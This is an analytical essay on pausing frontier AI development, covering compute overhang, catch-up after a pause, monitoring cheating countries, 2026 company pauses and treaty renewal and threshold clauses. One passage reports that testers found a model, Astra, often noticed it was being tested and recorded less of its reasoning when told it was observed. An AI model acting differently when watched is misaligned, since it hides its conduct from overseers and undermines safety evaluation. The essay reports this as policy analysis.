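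Over ten years, gains in algorithmic efficiency could outweigh the removal of chips. The hardwired pause plan would phase out the old training chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race. But if efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 59,000-fold in a decade, and developers with only 1% of today's training chips would have about 590 times today's effective compute. With gains of 1.5-fold a year, they would have slightly more than half of today's effective compute. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by some of the plan's authors, accepts that the length of the pause would depend on these gains.

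### Whether a pause ends in a jump

Developers who never paused would also have 56 times as much effective compute after two years, and would have used it as it grew. So on these assumptions, developers who paused could at most get to where they would have been without the pause. The remaining objection is that they would catch up quickly, without building the intermediate models.

Laboratories probably wouldn't catch up at once after a pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start of that period, its compute quadruples in the meantime, but its research only doubles in speed because the model assumes diminishing returns. By the paper's formula, it then needs about 11 months instead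 of 18. The pause therefore delays the final stage by about five months, which means the laboratory makes up more than half of the lost time.

In Gan's scenario, an early pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk, because the laboratory then waits with a model that is already dangerous.

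This doesn't refute the overhang argument. In the model, the danger of building a stronger system depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed, but people who worry about overhang believe that speed itself is dangerous. Gan concedes that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up fast could add risk. The scenario also starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

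A better reply is that some efficiency gains depend on the large training runs the pause would stop, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, the overhang would be 14-fold instead of 56-fold. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, though demand from users would sustain much of that spending.

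The other reply is that researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model of a pause by two countries, both continue their safety research. A 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. Those results assume that the danger ends for both countries once either one completes its development. If the slower country keeps developing, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the figures mainly show how much the benefit of a pause depends on what the countries do afterward.

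### Why a longer pause is harder to police

Growing compute also lets a country that cheats catch up faster. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It would need more than six because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the trailing country started cheating a year into the pause, it would have more compute and would need only 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to notice and restart.

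If that catch-up time is w months, monitoring in the example deters the follower only if it would detect a cheat at a rate of at least 0.383/w a month. The countries will pay for a rate of at most 0.056 a month, because beyond that the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. So the agreement works only while w is at least 6.9, and it fails after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would be unworkable from the start.

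Gan admits that there is no evidence for the values the example gives to survival and strategic control, so these dates mean little in themselves. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it gives negotiators a second reason to limit chips as well as training. Plan A's five-year pause would last well beyond the 32 months.

A scheduled restart can make cheating less dangerous. If a pause lasts 11 months and the follower cheats from the first day, the leader resumes before the follower can catch up, even if nobody detects the cheating. On these numbers, the leader could accept a pause of under a year without inspectors. The follower would still want proof that the leader had stopped. Cheating late also gains less than cheating early, because little of the pause is left. This weakens the usual argument that parties will cheat as an agreement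 nears its end, at least here.

### What the companies' pauses show

OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning on its newest models for just over two weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

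Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI's first pause settled much. Safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. If so, OpenAI did not require the testers to be confident in the model's safety before releasing it.

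Anthropic's delay of 30 November comes closer to a conditional limit. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress fell short. But Anthropic alone decides what counts as enough progress. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. This is a small-scale overhang, because the other research accumulates during the delay and speeds up the training run once it starts.

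Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or may have been reacting to something else.

These pauses show that a company can stop an expensive training run and start it again, but they are much weaker evidence about treaties. A pause is easier than an agreement between governments in one way, because a company acting alone chooses when to stop and resume, and doesn't have to trust a rival or admit its inspectors. It is harder in another, because competitors keep working and may take the company's customers. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A treaty could remove some of that competitive pressure. A few weeks is also too short to show whether governments would cheat, or what they would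 build instead.

A country that pauses AI development on its own may lose its lead more slowly than its government fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proven, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

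### Alternatives to a fixed date

Negotiators who want neither a fixed end date nor a permanent limit have several other options, which differ mainly in what happens if the parties can't reach a new agreement.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The limit lapses | The party readier to resume training |
| Renewal by default | The limit continues | The party that likes the existing terms |
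| Expiry tied to conditions | The limit continues | Whoever decides that the conditions are met |
| Scheduled review | The limit continues | Parties content with the text, if changes need unanimity |
| Adjustable threshold | The number stays, and better algorithms weaken it | Those who propose and approve changes |

If the limit has a fixed end date, a country with many training chips and a stock of unpublished research has less to lose from letting it lapse, so it can ask for concessions in return for renewal. Which country has that advantage may change during the pause. The United States might have more chips at signing, but China might have built its own supply by the end. Neither could know in advance which would be in the stronger bargaining position, and in Koremenos's theory that uncertainty is a reason to want renegotiation.

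A treaty that renews by default resembles a permanent treaty with a withdrawal clause, since the party that wants to end the limit has to act. A government that is only mildly dissatisfied may not do so, but Japan was dissatisfied enough to end the Washington Naval Treaty.

Ending an AI pause when a condition is met fits its purpose best, because its supporters want safety rather than a particular number of months. But Gan's scenario shows how long meeting a condition could take. If the chance of catastrophe is capped at about 1% a month, and the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap without new safety methods, researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. This takes at least 17 months with all of a laboratory's compute and the productivity the paper assumes, and at least 34 months at half that productivity.

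The scenario allows 30 months for all development, which is the usual 18 plus the year of delay possible before a rival catches up. In the paper's simulations, a cap that would normally cause a year's delay causes a delay of 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. At half productivity, the laboratory therefore can't meet both the cap and the deadline. Replacing a fixed end date with a condition makes the danger at the end of a pause certain but the length of the pause uncertain.

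Someone also has to decide when developers have met the condition. If companies assess themselves, they can declare success when a rival gets close. If every government has to agree, any one of them can prolong the limit by asking for more evidence, much as opponents of a full nuclear test ban could always demand better verification.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides for a review conference every three years, but a single party can block an amendment to the main text. A government that wants looser limits therefore gains little from a review unless it can threaten to leave. The draft makes leaving very difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other parties may still attack its AI projects afterwards if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

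The numbers in the draft treaty are much easier to change than its text. The draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical staff could immediately change these thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. This sunset clause gives the council leverage over the staff, because a change expires if the council does nothing.

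The United States and China would each have one vote on that council, with no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could approve a new threshold. The two countries have the most to lose and could both be outvoted, so they would probably demand different voting rules before joining.

Domestic law already contains an adjustable threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Either the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

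The Commission's changes to the threshold take effect unless opponents assemble a majority, which favours the Commission. Its power under the Act to amend the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

A provision that allows a compute threshold to be revised when technology changes doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so that it still covers equally capable models trained with less compute. But companies are also training larger models, and as more of these exceed the threshold, developers have reason to ask for a higher one.

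Amodei has proposed a similar power for an American agency. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could lengthen the wait considerably. Lifland estimates the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The agency would gain leverage over companies, which can't easily leave the country whose law binds them. But a state that dislikes a treaty body's new threshold can withdraw from the treaty, or refuse to join one that gives the body such a power.
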